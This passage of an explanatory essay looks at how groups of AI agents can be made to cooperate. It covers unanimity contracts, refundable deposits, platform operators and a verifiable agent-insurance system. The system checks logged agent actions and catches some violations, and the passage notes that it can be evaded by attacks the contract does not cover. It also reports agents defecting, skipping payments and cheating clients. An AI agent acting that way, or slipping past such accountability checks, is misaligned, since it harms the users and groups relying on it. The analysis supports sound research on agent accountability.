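A contract can bind the other members to punish a raider without needing the raider's consent. A raider would presumably refuse to sign a contract that fines raiders. In the raid example, each of the five potential victims has an incentive to leave the commitment to the other four. A contract that commits all five, but takes effect only if all five sign, changes that incentive. A member that refuses cancels the defence and loses 4, while one that signs gives up only 2, so every member has reason to sign.

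A single member that sides with the raider can block a contract that everyone must sign. A contract that needs only four signatures survives one refusal, but each member can again hope to be the one that stays out. Unanimity also becomes much harder in larger groups. If each member independently signs 95% of the time, everyone signs in 86% of cases in a group of three, but in under 1% of cases in a group of a hundred.

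### Deposits paid before any offence

A fine can't be collected if the offender has spent its money or left. A refundable deposit avoids this problem because an intermediary collects the money before any offence. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) shows how such deposits can restore cooperation in games of known length. Without them, selfish players in these games would defect from the first round, by the same backward reasoning that led many of Chupilkin's agents to attack immediately.

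In this scheme, every player sees the others' moves after each round and may then deposit a set amount with a neutral intermediary. If anyone defects or skips a deposit, all the players defect from then on. At the end, the intermediary refunds everyone except the first player to break the plan.

Suppose that the three players in CoopEval's public goods game know they will play ten rounds, each deposit 0.06 per round, and value later payoffs as much as earlier ones. A player that defects in the tenth round gains 0.5 but loses the 0.54 it has already deposited. If it defects in the ninth, it gains 0.5 but loses 0.48 in deposits and another 0.5 from the cooperation that would have followed. In the first round it has no deposit to lose, but by defecting it would lose nine later rounds of cooperation worth 0.5 each. In every round, then, a player would lose more than it gained by defecting. The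 threat of losing later cooperation is enough to deter defection in the early rounds, and the deposit is essential only in the last.

Several conditions must hold for this to work:

- The players must be patient enough that the threat of permanent defection would sustain cooperation in an endless game. Here, they must value the next round's payoff at more than half of the current one's.
- The game must be long enough for early defection to be unprofitable and for the deposits to build up. In many versions of the prisoner's dilemma, two or three rounds are enough.
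- The stake must be at least as large as the gain from defecting in the last round, which is 0.5 here.

Salizzoni and colleagues also show that a breach would do less damage to the group if some players kept contributing afterward. But the defector would keep benefiting from their contributions, so deterring it would take a larger deposit.

Members pay a deposit in advance and lose it if they defect, so if the deterrent works, everyone gets their money back. The deposits can still be large. In the raid example, a raider gains 10, so each of the six members would have to deposit more than 10, and the group would lock up over 60 to prevent losses of 20. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, point out that larger stakes also make honest work more expensive. But they argue that reputation alone may not be enough, because an agent with a bad reputation can return under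 a new identity. A good reputation may even increase the temptation to cheat by attracting more business to exploit.

Salizzoni and colleagues analyse the deposit scheme in theory, assuming rational players, and leave experiments to future work. In the collective-risk game, Qwen agents skipped their last payment even when doing so made them lose most of what they had, so the risk of losing a deposit might not have stopped them.

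### Who enforces the agreement?

Contracts and deposits depend on an outside party that can take an offender's money. In CoopEval, the software recorded every move correctly and made every payment. In Salizzoni and colleagues' deposit scheme, the intermediary must observe all moves and deposits, hold the money, follow the announced rule and remain solvent. They acknowledge that the scheme "relocates the commitment requirement rather than removing it".

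These devices therefore replace collective security more than they demonstrate it. The members of the League of Nations promised to punish one another because no authority above them could do so. CoopEval's agents had to agree on a rule and then act in their own interest, while the software identified the defector and fined it the agreed amount. Their success doesn't show that any of them would have acted against a defector without the software. The repetition condition is a better test of that because only the other players can respond to a defector. In that condition, the agents achieved only a third of the possible gain in the public goods game.

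In practice, many groups of agents will have a suitable outside party, because they will work on platforms that somebody owns. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a platform operator can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment. An operator can also require agents to sign the contract before joining, and can verify the identities of their owners so that an expelled defector can't return under another name. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a standard for AI agents modelled on the accounts in which online shops hold a buyer's payment. The client's fee stays locked until the agent's work passes an evaluation, and the agent's provider can also put up collateral before the agent handles the client's money.

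*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system of this kind. A company that provides an agent deposits money to back specific promises, such as that the agent will email only people on a list. The software running the agent logs its actions. A user who suspects a breach pays a bond and files a claim, which an independent verifier checks against the log. If the verifier confirms the breach, the user receives a payment from the company's deposit. If not, the company keeps the user's bond, which discourages false claims. The company also loses the dispute if it does not produce a matching log within three days.

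This system could work even if the agent ignores incentives, because the provider has money at stake and so would have reason to correct or withdraw the agent.

The system caught 63.6% of runs that contained a violation, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. When the agents also recorded permissions and other relevant information in a structured form, it caught 79.8%, with a false-positive rate of 7.4%. Fines have to be larger to make up for such errors. If the contract in the public goods game relied on a verifier with the first pair of error rates, a fine of 0.6 would no longer deter a defector, and the group would need a fine of about 0.88. With the second pair of error rates, a fine of about 0.69 would be enough. In both cases, the contract would sometimes fine members that had contributed.

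An outside enforcer can't protect a group in every situation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that agents trading over a decentralised network have no operator to appeal to, and their payments are final. A program on such a network can hold deposits, but it still needs reliable information about who broke the rules. Hua and colleagues' system covers only promises that a program can check from the log, and it assumes that the provider records the agent's actions faithfully. An aggressor would keep its deposit if it used a kind of attack that the contract didn't cover. An offender that controls the platform may also control the deposits.
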